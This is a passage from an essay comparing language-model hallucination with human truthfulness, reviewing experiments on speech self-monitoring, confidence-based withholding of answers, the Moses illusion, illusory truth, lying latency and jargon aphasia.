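The theorem holds for anything that produces statements with definite probabilities, whether or not it understands them. The proof does not mention tokens, neural networks or next-word prediction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that people also produce one word at a time, and that this does not affect the result.

In the proof of the rule about single appearances, an arbitrary fact that never came up in training has no influence on the finished model. The proof can therefore treat a person's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training ended. No amount of intelligence or understanding of the word "birthday" would help the model get the date right, but checking a birth certificate would, because it provides information that the training sample lacked.

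So the bound gives little support to step 3 of the five-step argument, according to which the errors come from lacking a test for truth. Under the bound, they come from gaps in the evidence and from a training goal that rewards answering as often, and as definitely, as people who know. People have similar gaps, but they can usually say that they don't know. Someone who had read only the birthdays of those 60 people, and had to name a date for all 100 as readily as the source does, would be wrong about nearly all of the other 40.

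## Experiments on how speakers catch their own errors

Psychologists have studied how people catch slips of the tongue much more closely than whether they notice gaps in what they know. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, report that speakers revise about one utterance in ten. They also give correction rates from Sieb Nooteboom's reanalysis of slips published by the linguist Rudolf Meringer. Speakers corrected 70 to 80 percent of sound errors, such as "bood geer" for "good beer", but only 50 to 63 percent of word-choice errors.

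A wrong word is more likely than a garbled one to make a true statement false, and speakers did not correct more than a third of their wrong words. They may have noticed some of them but left them because the listener would understand anyway. Some revisions also don't correct an error. In an example from Levelt (1984), a speaker said "a line to the yellow disc, to a yellow disc", changing "the" to "a" because they had not mentioned the disc before, although the first version wasn't false.

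### The perceptual loop

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt developed the best-known theory of how speakers do this. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 spontaneous repairs and found that speakers stop promptly when they detect trouble, although they tend to finish a word if that word is correct. One of his examples is a speaker describing a route through a network of coloured points, who said "to the ye- to the orange node". On Levelt's account, this is what happened:

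1. The speaker forms a message, that the route goes on to the orange node.
2. She looks for words to express it, but picks "yellow" by mistake.
3. She assembles the sounds of "yellow" into a plan for speaking.
4. The plan goes to her mouth, and a copy goes to the system she uses to understand other people's speech. This is the inner loop.
5. That system works out that the plan means yellow. A monitor compares this with the message, finds that they differ, and interrupts her, but she has already said "ye-".
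6. She starts the phrase again with "orange".

If the speaker misses the mistake in the inner loop, she may still catch it in the outer loop. She hears herself say "yellow", understands the word as she would if someone else had said it, and compares it with what she meant to say.

Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor*, quotes Levelt's own list of what the monitor checks. In plainer words, it covers:

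- whether the words express the message that the speaker intended
- whether the message and its wording suit the situation
- whether the sounds and grammar are correct

### Evidence of checking before speech

The outer loop is slow, since hearing a word, recognising it and stopping takes an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds. Roelofs (2020) points out in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* that speakers sometimes break off only 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error begins. They must have detected those errors by some means other than listening.

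People also catch errors when they can't hear themselves properly. James Lackner and Betty Tuller played loud noise to speakers, who still detected 84 percent of their errors in where the mouth forms a consonant, such as "t" for "k", compared with 92 percent without the noise. For errors in voicing, such as "d" for "t", detection fell from 72 percent to 19 percent. Hearing therefore seems to matter much more for detecting voicing errors. The noise did not fully isolate the inner loop, because speakers can feel their mouths move and some sound reaches the ear through the bones of the skull.

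Michael Motley and his colleagues tested whether people check their words before saying them. They showed people word pairs whose first sounds followed one order, such as k then t, and then a pair with the order reversed, such as "tool kits". This makes people liable to swap the first sounds. The swap turns "tool carts" into the harmless "cool tarts", but it turns "tool kits" into a vulgar phrase. People made fewer of the vulgar slips. When a vulgar slip was possible, they also showed a stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, even if they read the words correctly. They had probably formed the vulgar phrase inwardly and stopped themselves from saying it.

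This is good evidence that people check their speech before saying it aloud, and that what they want to avoid affects the check. But Motley's participants were checking for decency, and the swapped phrases about carts or kits were not claims about the world, so the experiment could not show whether people check their statements for truth in the same way.

### Conflict and prediction

Levelt's monitor depends on comprehension of the planned words, but Nazbanou Nozari and her colleagues proposed one that doesn't. When a speaker is about to name something, several words become active in her mind to different degrees. If "orange" is far more active than "yellow", an error is unlikely. If the two are nearly equally active, they conflict and an error is likely. A monitor that measured only this difference could detect a probable error without identifying the right word. Nozari compares it to a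 smoke detector, which signals a probable fire without any concept of fire.

In computer simulations, one setting of this alarm caught about half of the errors and went off for fewer than 1 percent of correct words. But correct words are so much more common than errors that false alarms could still outnumber the errors caught. If a speaker made 10 errors in 1,000 words, the alarm would catch about 5 of them, but it could also go off for up to 9 correct words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker add that the theory doesn't explain how a speaker gets from the alarm to the right word.

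The conflict account matters to the comparison with machines because the error signal it describes does not depend on meaning. A language model has a similar signal in the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens. If Nozari is right, a text predictor could make at least one of the kinds of check that people make on their speech. However, the gap may be small only because either word would fit.

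*Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* (Pickering and Garrod, 2014) extends an account of movement control to speech. Someone reaching for a cup predicts where her hand will end up, compares the prediction with the actual movement, and uses any difference to adjust. The mechanism that makes the prediction is called a forward model. Pickering and Garrod propose that speakers likewise predict the meaning, grammar and sound of what they are about to say. The speaker in Levelt's example would have predicted a word starting with the first vowel of "orange". When she produced a "y" instead, she would have noticed from the mismatch that something was wrong, without having to work out what "yellow" means.

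There is good evidence for such predictions about sound. In one experiment, speakers read words aloud while hearing their own voices through headphones. When researchers altered a vowel in what they heard, the speakers began to shift their pronunciation in the opposite direction within about a tenth of a second. Nozari doubts that the idea extends to the choice of words, because a comparison requires two separate representations. The brain has these for sounds, one of how a sound feels to make and one of how it sounds, but Nozari knows of no evidence that it stores two separate sets of words, one for speaking and one for listening.

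### The exchange between Roelofs and Nozari

Ardi Roelofs, who had worked with Levelt, defended the perceptual loop in 2020 against three arguments from Nozari and her colleagues. One was that speakers who listened to their inner speech while talking would hear every word twice. Roelofs replied that the inner plan lacks the detail of real sound, and that people can keep their inner and spoken words apart. In an experiment he cites, people silently translated words and searched the translations for a particular sound while counting aloud. Nozari pointed out that counting slowed them down, by an average of 62 milliseconds for sounds at the start of a word. Roelofs accepted that inner and overt speech interfere with each other but said people could still do the task.

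Another argument came from patients with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Some of them understand speech well but monitor their own speech poorly, and others show the reverse pattern. Roelofs answered that monitoring also requires a comparison, which brain damage could affect separately. The last argument was about an electrical signal that the brain produces just after an error. Nozari holds that the signal appears even when people are unaware of the error, which would be hard to explain if monitoring relied on conscious understanding. Roelofs cited a review which concluded that the evidence does not show the signal to be unrelated to awareness. Both claims could be true, since the signal might appear without awareness but be stronger with it.

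Roelofs and Nozari also disagreed about eye movements. People who hear the Dutch word *buffel* tend to glance at the printed word *buffer*, which begins the same way. Falk Huettig and Robert Hartsuiker used this tendency to test whether speakers listen inwardly to their speech plans. They asked people to name a picture shown with three printed words, including one that began like the picture's name. If people were listening inwardly, they should have begun to glance at the similar word at about the moment they started to speak. The extra glances came later, when they could have been hearing their own voices. Gauvin, Hartsuiker and Huettig (2013), in *Speech monitoring and phonologically-mediated eye gaze in language perception and production*, found a similar delay of 200 to 400 milliseconds when forty Dutch speakers read printed words aloud. Roelofs objected that people in the picture-naming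 experiment had no reason to look earlier. Nozari replied that nobody makes such glances deliberately. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, agreed but maintained that the absence of early glances was not evidence against inner listening.

The exchange did not settle the matter. Nozari concluded that speaking involves processes too different for a single monitor to cover. Roelofs thought it was simpler to explain monitoring by the system for understanding speech, which everybody needs anyway. They agree that people can monitor what they say aloud by listening to it.

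Nozari also describes experiments in which people typed words from dictation and then said whether they had made an error. In 10 to 20 percent of the cases where they had corrected an error, they were not aware of having made it. This result may not decide between the theories, since Roelofs says that a monitor based on comprehension need not be conscious and deliberate either. But it does count against the idea that speakers knowingly examine each sentence, which step 1 of the five-step argument can easily suggest.

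### Hearing a word you did not say

All these theories assume that the speaker starts with a definite message. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) questioned this in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* by making people hear their own voice saying something they had not said.

The analysis covered 78 Swedish speakers who took a Stroop test, in which people see a colour word and name the colour it is printed in. Each person saw 250 words and wore a headset that blocked most outside sound and played back their own voice. An experimenter in a hidden room recorded them saying *grå* (grey) and *grön* (green). Four times during the test, as the person said one of these words, the equipment blocked it from the headphones and played the recording of the other instead. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also appeared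 after four words that the experimenter had not altered, and people correctly repeated those words 99.4 percent of the time.

People who noticed one swap began to watch for others, so Lind and colleagues excluded every trial after a person's first detection, which left 155 trials. When the recording was well synchronised with the voice, people detected 32 percent of the swaps, and only 4 percent counted as certain detections. When the timing was worse, they detected 55.5 percent. People responded to the 91 undetected swaps in several ways.

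| Response to an undetected swap | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the word they had heard | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves without prompting, as in "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gave the word they had really said, but explained later that they were correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
| Unclear | 14 | 15.4% |

In the first three groups, people believed they had said a word they had only heard. These groups make up 85 percent of the undetected swaps and about half of the 155 trials.

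Lind and colleagues infer that speakers learn what they have said partly by listening to themselves. In a companion paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues go further and propose that people often start to speak with only a vague idea of what they mean, and that hearing themselves helps to make it definite. They concede that they don't know how far the result applies to everyday speech.

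*Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2015) replies to a commentary that raised three objections. The critics calculated that people had detected about 73 percent of the swaps, but that figure counts as detected all 129 trials that Lind and colleagues left out and the 14 unclear ones. Lind and colleagues answered that people who know about the trick no longer monitor as they normally would. The fairest figure seems to be the detection rate for each person's first swap, which requires no such exclusions. That rate is 38 percent, and half of those swaps were badly timed.

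The critics also said that a recording in headphones doesn't sound like one's own voice, so any voice might have had the same effect. Lind and colleagues accepted this possibility, because they think people will take any sufficiently plausible speech as evidence of what they said. Finally, the critics argued that the Stroop test demands so much concentration that it leaves little for monitoring. Lind and colleagues replied that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because there is a right answer and people have just seen it. Gauvin and Hartsuiker agree with the critics on this point and don't regard the experiment as conclusive evidence against monitoring by perception.

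The experiment supports the narrower claim much better than the broader one. People had named the right colour aloud, so something had selected the right word before they heard anything. Those who said "I mean grey" also still knew which answer they wanted to give. They were wrong only about which word they had said, because they trusted what they heard, and so they "corrected" an answer that was already right.

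### What the monitor lets through

A sincere mistake, like Anna's about the sprinkler, gets past this monitor whichever theory is right. If the speaker in Levelt's example had misread the diagram and believed that the next node was yellow, the word "yellow" would have matched both her message and her prediction. If she had been sure of the colour, "orange" would not have competed with "yellow", and there would have been no conflict to detect.

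The monitor protects truthfulness to some extent, though it misses many wrong words. A speaker who knows the right colour but says the wrong one will mislead her listener unless she catches the slip.

In Levelt's account, the monitor can do more than compare speech with the message. He thought speakers apply the same knowledge to their own speech as to other people's. A listener who hears a politician promise to "restore chaos and order" uses general knowledge to tell that something has gone wrong, and a speaker might sometimes notice in the same way that what she is saying can't be true. But the faults Levelt expected her to find were things like ambiguity, vagueness and incoherence, and a sentence can be false without having any of them.

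Speakers can also break off in the middle of a word when the world changes. In experiments that Pickering and Garrod describe, people sometimes did this when the picture they were naming changed into a different one. A football commentator does the same when the player he is describing loses the ball. These speakers are responding to new evidence, so this is a real check against the world. But Pickering and Garrod place it outside the speech monitor, because the speaker's message itself changes. The commentator could not correct himself in this way if he were describing a game from memory.

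The same monitor works when a speaker is lying. If a man means to say that an orange node is yellow but accidentally begins "to the or-", the monitor should stop him in time to replace the true word, "orange", with the false one, "yellow".

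## Experiments on whether people check statements against what they know

The man who lies about the orange node already has an opinion about its colour, and his speech monitor checks only his wording. It is harder to study whether people also check the opinions behind their words, because an experimenter has to separate the answers that come to mind from the answers a person is willing to give.

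### Answering and holding back

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same quiz twice. It had 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who was the first emperor of Rome. In the first round, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second, they could leave questions blank. They won money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones.

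Koriat and Goldsmith's model of the second round has four steps:

1. The person searches her memory and settles on her best candidate for an answer.
2. She assesses the probability that it is right.
3. She compares this probability with a threshold, which depends on how much she gains by a right answer and loses by a wrong one.
4. She gives the answer if it reaches the threshold, and otherwise says that she doesn't know.

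They score the result in two ways. Accuracy is the share of the answers given that are right. Quantity is the share of all the questions that the person answers correctly. The two are equal when she has to answer everything. (This is accuracy in what people report, which is narrower than Williams's virtue.)

Suppose Anna takes a ten-question quiz and wins a point for each right answer. Her confidence ratings are 100, 95, 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent for her six right answers, and 70, 40, 10 and 0 percent for her four wrong answers.

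| Anna's threshold | Answers given | Right | Accuracy | Quantity | Points if a mistake costs 1 | Points if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (she must answer) | 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 2 | −34 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 83% | 50% | 4 | −5 |
| 91% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 2 | 2 |

Holding back makes Anna more accurate, but she also loses some right answers, and she loses more of them with a stricter threshold. Her gain depends entirely on step 2. If her ratings were unrelated to which answers were right, the six answers she gave at a threshold of 50 percent would include only 3.6 right ones on average. Her accuracy would stay at 60 percent, and her quantity would fall to 36 percent.

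The Haifa students did much better than that. Some had to recall the answers, and others chose from five options. A mistake in the second round cost one group 1 shekel, as much as a right answer earned, and cost another group 10.

| | Must answer | Mistake costs 1: accuracy | Mistake costs 1: quantity | Mistake costs 10: accuracy | Mistake costs 10: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
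| Multiple choice | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The students who faced the higher penalty happened to know more to begin with. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this, the higher penalty raised accuracy from about 81 to 89 percent and lowered quantity from about 45 to 39 percent across both versions of the quiz. Without the adjustment, the higher penalty does not seem to lower quantity in the recall group.

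Students changed only about 1 percent of their answers between the rounds, so their accuracy rose almost entirely because they dropped answers. They also chose sensibly which to drop. In the recall version, when one of a student's right answers was compared with one of their wrong answers, the student was more confident of the right one well over nine times in ten, excluding ties. A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92 percent of the decisions to answer or hold back. The thresholds averaged 61 percent with the low penalty and 84 percent with the high one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* sets the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, which gives ideal thresholds of 50 and 91 percent. The students therefore raised their thresholds when the penalty was higher, but by less than the ideal amount.

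These experiments are the best evidence for step 1 of the five-step argument. People can tell many of their right answers from their wrong ones without looking anything up, and they use this ability to avoid saying false things when mistakes have serious consequences. They can also avoid mistakes by being vague. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*, give the example of a witness who says that something happened between noon and midnight because she isn't sure that it was at 5:23.

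In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith had half of the students take the optional round first, before they had rated anything, and the pattern was much the same. This suggests that students didn't assess their answers only because someone had just asked them for ratings. These students still had money at stake, though, which people usually don't in casual conversation.

### The capital of Australia

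The second experiment also included questions that tend to mislead people about how much they know. For example, many people confidently say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. Thirty students answered 30 of these deceptive questions, mixed with 30 ordinary ones and 30 very hard ones.

On the ordinary questions, the option to hold back raised accuracy from 28 to 75 percent. On the deceptive questions, it raised accuracy only from 12 to 21 percent. About four in five of the answers students chose to give to the deceptive questions were wrong, even though they lost as much for each mistake as they won for each right answer. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith put together a set of ordinary and very hard questions on which students did about as badly as on the deceptive ones when they had to answer. On that set, the option to hold back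 raised accuracy from 11 to 63 percent.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers to the deceptive questions were right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 95 percent of the time on the ordinary questions, but only about 63 percent of the time on the deceptive ones, where chance would give 50. Yet the students relied on their confidence almost as heavily on the deceptive questions as on the ordinary ones. Koriat and Goldsmith assume that people have no direct access to whether an answer is right and so have nothing better than confidence to go on, a view Davidson would have shared for other reasons.

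People's confidence in an answer seems to depend partly on how easily it came to mind. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay had people read possible answers to general-knowledge questions beforehand. Those answers then came to mind more readily, and people were surer of them whether they were right or wrong. Ease is useful evidence, since right answers usually come more easily, but it is produced by the same act of remembering as the answer itself. People who think Sydney is Australia's capital have heard about the city so often that the name comes to mind, and comes easily, for the same reason. Someone who remembered that Australians built a new capital because Sydney and Melbourne both wanted the honour would have a much more independent check. The quiz results don't show how often students made a check like that and how often they merely noticed that an answer had come quickly.

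### A dispute about the threshold

The psychologist Philip Higham analyses such experiments with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions that rest on noisy evidence. He used questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, with a penalty of either a quarter of a point or 4 points for a mistake. In this approach, each answer arrives with some amount of felt evidence. The amounts for right answers and for wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, with the right answers higher on average, and the person reports whatever lies above a cut-off. Let H be the share of her right answers that she reports and F the share of her wrong ones. How well she tells them apart is

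d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(H) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share H of the area below it. At a threshold of 50 percent, Anna reports five of her six right answers and one of her four wrong ones, so H is 0.83, F is 0.25, and d′ is 0.97 + 0.67, or 1.64. If she reported right and wrong answers equally often, d′ would be zero.

Higham objects to the way Koriat and Goldsmith estimate thresholds, because it takes people's confidence ratings at face value. In one of his experiments, some participants were told after each question whether they had been right. Their thresholds, calculated by Koriat and Goldsmith's method, were lower than those of the other participants. Higham thinks that both groups were equally sure and equally willing to answer, but that the people given feedback had begun to use lower ratings for the same level of confidence. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy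 Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, replies that learning of their mistakes may have made them less sure, and that they then lowered their threshold to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. The available data were not enough to show which explanation was right.

Goldsmith also argues that Higham's method is open to the opposite error. Misleading information can make witnesses surer of everything they remember, true or false. Signal detection measures would then make it look as if the witnesses had become more willing to risk a mistake, when they had underestimated the risk. This difference matters a great deal for truthfulness, because a witness who knowingly takes a greater risk is careless, while one who underestimates it is sincere but misled. Goldsmith's point seems the more important one for research on false memories, where experimenters try to raise people's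 confidence in things that never happened.

Higham and Goldsmith agree on the main finding despite their dispute. Both hold that people evaluate an answer after it comes to mind and before they report it, and both find that people withhold more answers when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

### White trains and sour trains

Students who are losing money have a good reason to check. Researchers have mostly studied reading to find out whether people also check without being given a reason.

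In the Netherlands, Peter Hagoort and his colleagues recorded the electrical activity of 30 people's brains while sentences appeared on a screen one word at a time. One sentence was "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", which Dutch people know to be true. Other versions replaced "yellow" with "white", which makes the sentence false, or with "sour", which makes it nonsense. The brain produces a dip in voltage, known as the N400, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that fits badly with what came before. Both "white" and "sour" enlarged the N400. The effect began at about 300 milliseconds for both words and was only slightly larger for "sour".

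Readers seem to use their knowledge of what words mean and their knowledge of the facts at the same time. If they first worked out what a sentence meant and then compared it with the facts, the effect of "white" should have come later. Understanding a sentence is still different from knowing whether it is true, since someone can understand "It is raining in Lima" without knowing whether it is raining there.

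It is less certain that the N400 reflects a judgment of truth. *When Elephants Fly* (2009) describes it as a measure of how easily the reader can fit a word into the sentence. Ira Fischler and his colleagues found in 1983 that "A robin is not a tree", which is true, produced a larger N400 than "A robin is not a bird", which is false. The size of the response followed the association between the words, whether or not the sentence contained "not". When Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg (2008) used more natural negative sentences, such as one saying that scuba diving with proper equipment isn't very dangerous, the response did follow truth. Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort (2007) put short passages before sentences like the one about trains and found that the passage and the reader's general knowledge both changed the size of the response, with neither overriding the other.

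The N400 therefore seems to reflect how well a word fits with everything the reader has in mind at that moment. For familiar facts, the word that fits best is often the true one. But a language model makes a similar distinction if it gives "white" a lower probability than "yellow" after "The Dutch trains are", so the N400 provides little evidence of a difference between people and machines.

### Rejecting a false sentence without trying

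The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that understanding a statement involves accepting it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. He attributed the idea to Spinoza. In experiments by Gilbert and his colleagues, people learned statements, some about an imaginary animal called a glark, each labeled true or false. Distracting people while the label was on the screen made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false.

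These people knew nothing about glarks, so they could not check the statements against what they knew. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) repeated the experiment with statements about real things. Thirty-six students read statements such as "Soft soap is edible", on which most people have firm opinions, and "Toothpaste contains sulfur", on which most do not. A label then marked each statement as true or false. In half of the trials, a tone sounded with the label, and the students had to press a key as fast as they could. Later they judged the statements under time pressure.

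The tone reduced correct judgments of false statements about unfamiliar matters from 55 to 45 percent, much as Gilbert would expect. When students could recognise the statements as false, correct judgments fell only from 83 to 79 percent, which was not statistically significant. Richter and colleagues conclude that people with relevant knowledge can reject a falsehood quickly, without the effortful second step.

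The 4-point drop narrowly missed significance in a sample of only 36 people, so the tone may well have had a small effect there too. Students could also have ignored the labels and judged the familiar statements from general knowledge at the end. Richter and colleagues tested this by shortening the time allowed for the final judgment. The shorter limits hurt performance less on familiar statements that students had seen earlier than on familiar statements they had not seen. This suggests that students did some of the judging during the first reading.

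Two further experiments give better evidence that the check is involuntary. People saw words one at a time and judged only whether each was spelled correctly. They did not know at first that the words formed true or false sentences. A false sentence interfered with answering "yes" to the spelling question, and a true one interfered with answering "no". People evidently checked the sentences for truth, even though this didn't help them judge the spelling and even got in the way. Richter and colleagues call this interference an epistemic Stroop effect, after the colour-naming test.

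People check some statements against what they know without deciding to, but only when the relevant knowledge is firm and comes to mind quickly. All of these experiments used sentences that somebody else wrote. If Levelt is right that speakers understand their own speech with the system they use for other people's, the same check might cover what they say themselves, but Richter and colleagues did not test that.

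### How many animals Moses took

Readers can notice within half a second that a sentence gives the wrong colour for a train, yet miss a much larger mistake. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Around four in five said "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Another question asked what swallowed Joshua, although the man swallowed in the Bible story was Jonah.

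Erickson and Mattson told people beforehand that some questions might have something wrong with them, and to say so if they did. People read each question aloud, so they did not skip the name. They could also take as long as they liked, so time pressure was not the cause. But hardly anyone misses the error when the question names Nixon instead of Noah. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with beards and a connection to water, so the question with Moses in it nearly fits what people remember.

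One objection is that "two" isn't a false statement, and that people may simply be answering the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. This would explain a good deal in ordinary conversation, where correcting every slip is tiresome, but it explains less here because the instructions asked for corrections. In a 1991 study by Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit, people who studied the true facts just before the test still missed many of the substitutions. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people retrieve the right fact but compare it with the question only roughly.

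A rough comparison with memory would explain the results for both the Moses question and the Dutch trains. It catches a word that clashes with what people remember, but misses a wrong word that is closely related to the right one. Many false statements that people make in good faith contain this second kind of error, such as a neighbouring year or the wrong one of two brothers, so this is a serious gap in the check.

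### Falsehoods that people have met before

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to read and understand, and that people take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. For years most researchers assumed that knowledge would prevent the effect. They expected that someone who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean would not be swayed by reading twice that it is the Atlantic.

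Lisa Fazio and her colleagues tested whether people check statements against what they know in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Students first read a set of statements and rated how interesting they were. They then rated the truth of the same statements, mixed with new ones, on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Finally, they took a knowledge test so the experimenters could tell which falsehoods each student knew enough to recognise. One false statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made statements like this seem truer even to students who could correctly name the kilt.

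A second experiment asked for a plain "true" or "false", and Fazio and her colleagues compared two models of how people decide. For a false statement, let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that she relies on fluency and so says "true", and g the probability that she says "true" when she is guessing. If people consult their knowledge first and turn to fluency only when they find nothing, then

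P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × g]

If fluency comes first, and people consult their knowledge only when they don't rely on it, then

P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × g

Suppose K is 0.6 and g is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.1. Under either model, a person calls a new falsehood true 20 percent of the time. Repetition raises this to 22 percent if knowledge comes first and to 28 percent if fluency does. The difference is largest when K is 1, meaning that a person is certain to find the relevant knowledge if she looks for it. Repetition then has no effect on her if knowledge comes first, but if fluency does, she will call the repeated falsehood true 10 percent of the time.

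The second model, which *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes as one in which fluency dominates, fitted the students' answers better. This doesn't mean that people usually ignore what they know. In the example, F is only 0.1. The shifts in the first experiment were also a fraction of a point on the six-point scale, and someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" still wouldn't assert the statement. The experiment shows that people can occasionally fail to use exactly the knowledge they need, even when they have enough time.

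### Rejecting one's own argument

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, 2016) used another deception to test how strictly people check their own reasoning. Two of the researchers had also worked on the experiment with swapped colour words. Participants answered short problems about greengrocers. In one, a shop sells apples, among other things, and none of the apples are organic. The right conclusion is that some of the shop's fruit isn't organic, though it is tempting to conclude that none of it is.

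People chose an answer, then wrote down their reasons and could change their answer. Most kept it. Next they saw answers and arguments supposedly from other participants who had disagreed with them, and decided whether to accept those instead. In one case the answer and argument were their own, and the program told them they had originally chosen something else.

Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who did not, 56 percent in the first experiment and 58 percent in the second rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it defended a wrong answer than if it defended a right one, so they weren't just being contrary.

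People who could see the flaw in an argument had therefore missed it, or had not looked for it, when the argument was theirs. They had all the information both times, and only their belief about whose argument it was had changed. The percentages leave out everyone who saw through the trick. Those people may have been more attentive throughout, so the figure for people in general could be lower. The problems also tested reasoning from given facts, not memory for facts. Still, the results count against the view that speakers routinely test what they say. They fit better with Brandom's account, in which a speaker makes a claim and other people do much of the testing.

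### Whether honesty takes an extra step

If people had to check each statement before making it, the checking should add to the time it takes to tell the truth. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Kristina Suchotzki and her colleagues combined 114 studies in which 3,307 participants answered simple questions on a computer, truthfully on some trials and falsely on others. A typical question asks whether the participant did something that morning, and its colour shows whether to lie. Participants took longer to lie than to tell the truth. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology, even after a correction for unpublished studies that found no effect.

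The natural reading is that the truth comes to mind first and honest speech needs no extra step, while a liar has to hold the truth back and say something else.

That may be right about sincerity. Saying what you believe does seem to be the easier course, at least with simple questions about yourself. But it doesn't follow that honest speakers skip the check against what they know. Let r be the time it takes to retrieve an answer, c the time to check it, s the time to respond, and x the extra time a lie requires. A liar who wants to be sure of saying something false must also find out what is true. So

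time for a truth = r + c + s

time for a lie = r + c + s + x

and the difference is x, whatever c is. The check could take half a second or no time at all, and the studies would find the same gap. To measure c, an experimenter would have to compare honest answers that people had checked with honest answers that they hadn't, and nobody can tell the two apart from the outside.

How much longer people take to lie than to tell the truth also depends on the task. In most of these studies the experimenter tells people when to lie, so some of the delay may come from following a rule that changes from one question to the next. The delay was shorter when people were told to avoid being caught. Although lying is slower, people are not always honest when they have no time to think. Nils Köbis and his colleagues (2019) pooled experiments in which people could earn money by lying, some of them under time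 pressure or while distracted. Pushing people to rely on intuition made them lie more when the lie hurt nobody in particular, but had no clear effect when there was an identifiable victim.

### What the check adds

The Haifa quiz comes closest to measuring how much people's truthfulness depends on checking. When students had to answer every question, 47 percent of their recalled answers were right. When they could withhold some, 76 percent of the answers they gave were right. Checking made their answers much more reliable, but it produced almost none of the right ones, which students had already given in the first round. It would have improved accuracy less on easier questions. Someone asked her own name will be right whether or not she checks her answer, and most everyday statements are probably closer to that than to naming the first emperor of Rome.

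This supports the weak reading of "depends", on which people would be less reliable without the check. It also indicates how much less reliable, at least on hard questions with money at stake. The strong reading, on which people could not be truthful without a working check, seems unlikely. People fail to notice when a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah, and they accept their own bad arguments, yet they remain truthful about most things.

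A defender of the strong reading could point out that the students who had to answer every question could still assess their answers, since they rated each one as they went. They may also have rejected some bad candidates while searching their memories, before they had an answer to report. Koriat and Goldsmith's model doesn't explain the search itself, so it can't exclude this possibility. Settling the matter would require testing people who had lost the ability to check their answers but could still remember and speak.

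## Clinical cases of fluent speech without reliable checking

Brain damage sometimes comes close to producing people who speak fluently without checking what they say. Some patients talk easily and at length, make many errors, and seem not to notice. But it is hard to find a patient who has lost only the ability to check.

### The solicitor and the "cark"

In jargon aphasia, which usually follows a stroke towards the back of the brain's left half, people speak fluently but make little sense. Butterworth (1979), in *Hesitation and the Production of Verbal Paraphasias and Neologisms in Jargon Aphasia*, describes K.C., a 72-year-old retired solicitor. In an interview two months after his collapse, K.C. spoke 109 words a minute, within the normal range, with normal intonation and mostly sound grammar. Of his 2,230 words, 164 were not English words and another 35 were plainly the wrong word. He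 called a chair something like a "cark". When asked about a telephone, he offered to show the interviewer what it was, then talked about an "elencom".

K.C. knew that people had trouble understanding him but had little idea why. He sometimes corrected himself, changing "Then I had to get" to "I then had to get", for example. He made 17 such restarts, a slightly higher rate than that of healthy speakers, but only three occurred near an invented word.

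K.C. hesitated before 51 percent of his invented words but only 18 percent of his real ones, and healthy speakers also hesitate when they are looking for a less predictable word. These pauses count against the view, held by many neurologists, that jargon is produced because nothing inhibits it. Butterworth concludes that K.C. searched for a word, failed to find it, and filled the gap with a made-up one. The same damage would explain why he didn't reject the made-up word. If the links between sounds and meanings had failed in both directions, he could neither get from the idea of a chair to the word "chair" nor tell that "cark" was wrong. On this account, K.C. failed to catch his errors because he had lost much of the vocabulary he needed to check them, not because he had lost a separate checking ability.

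### Hearing the error on tape

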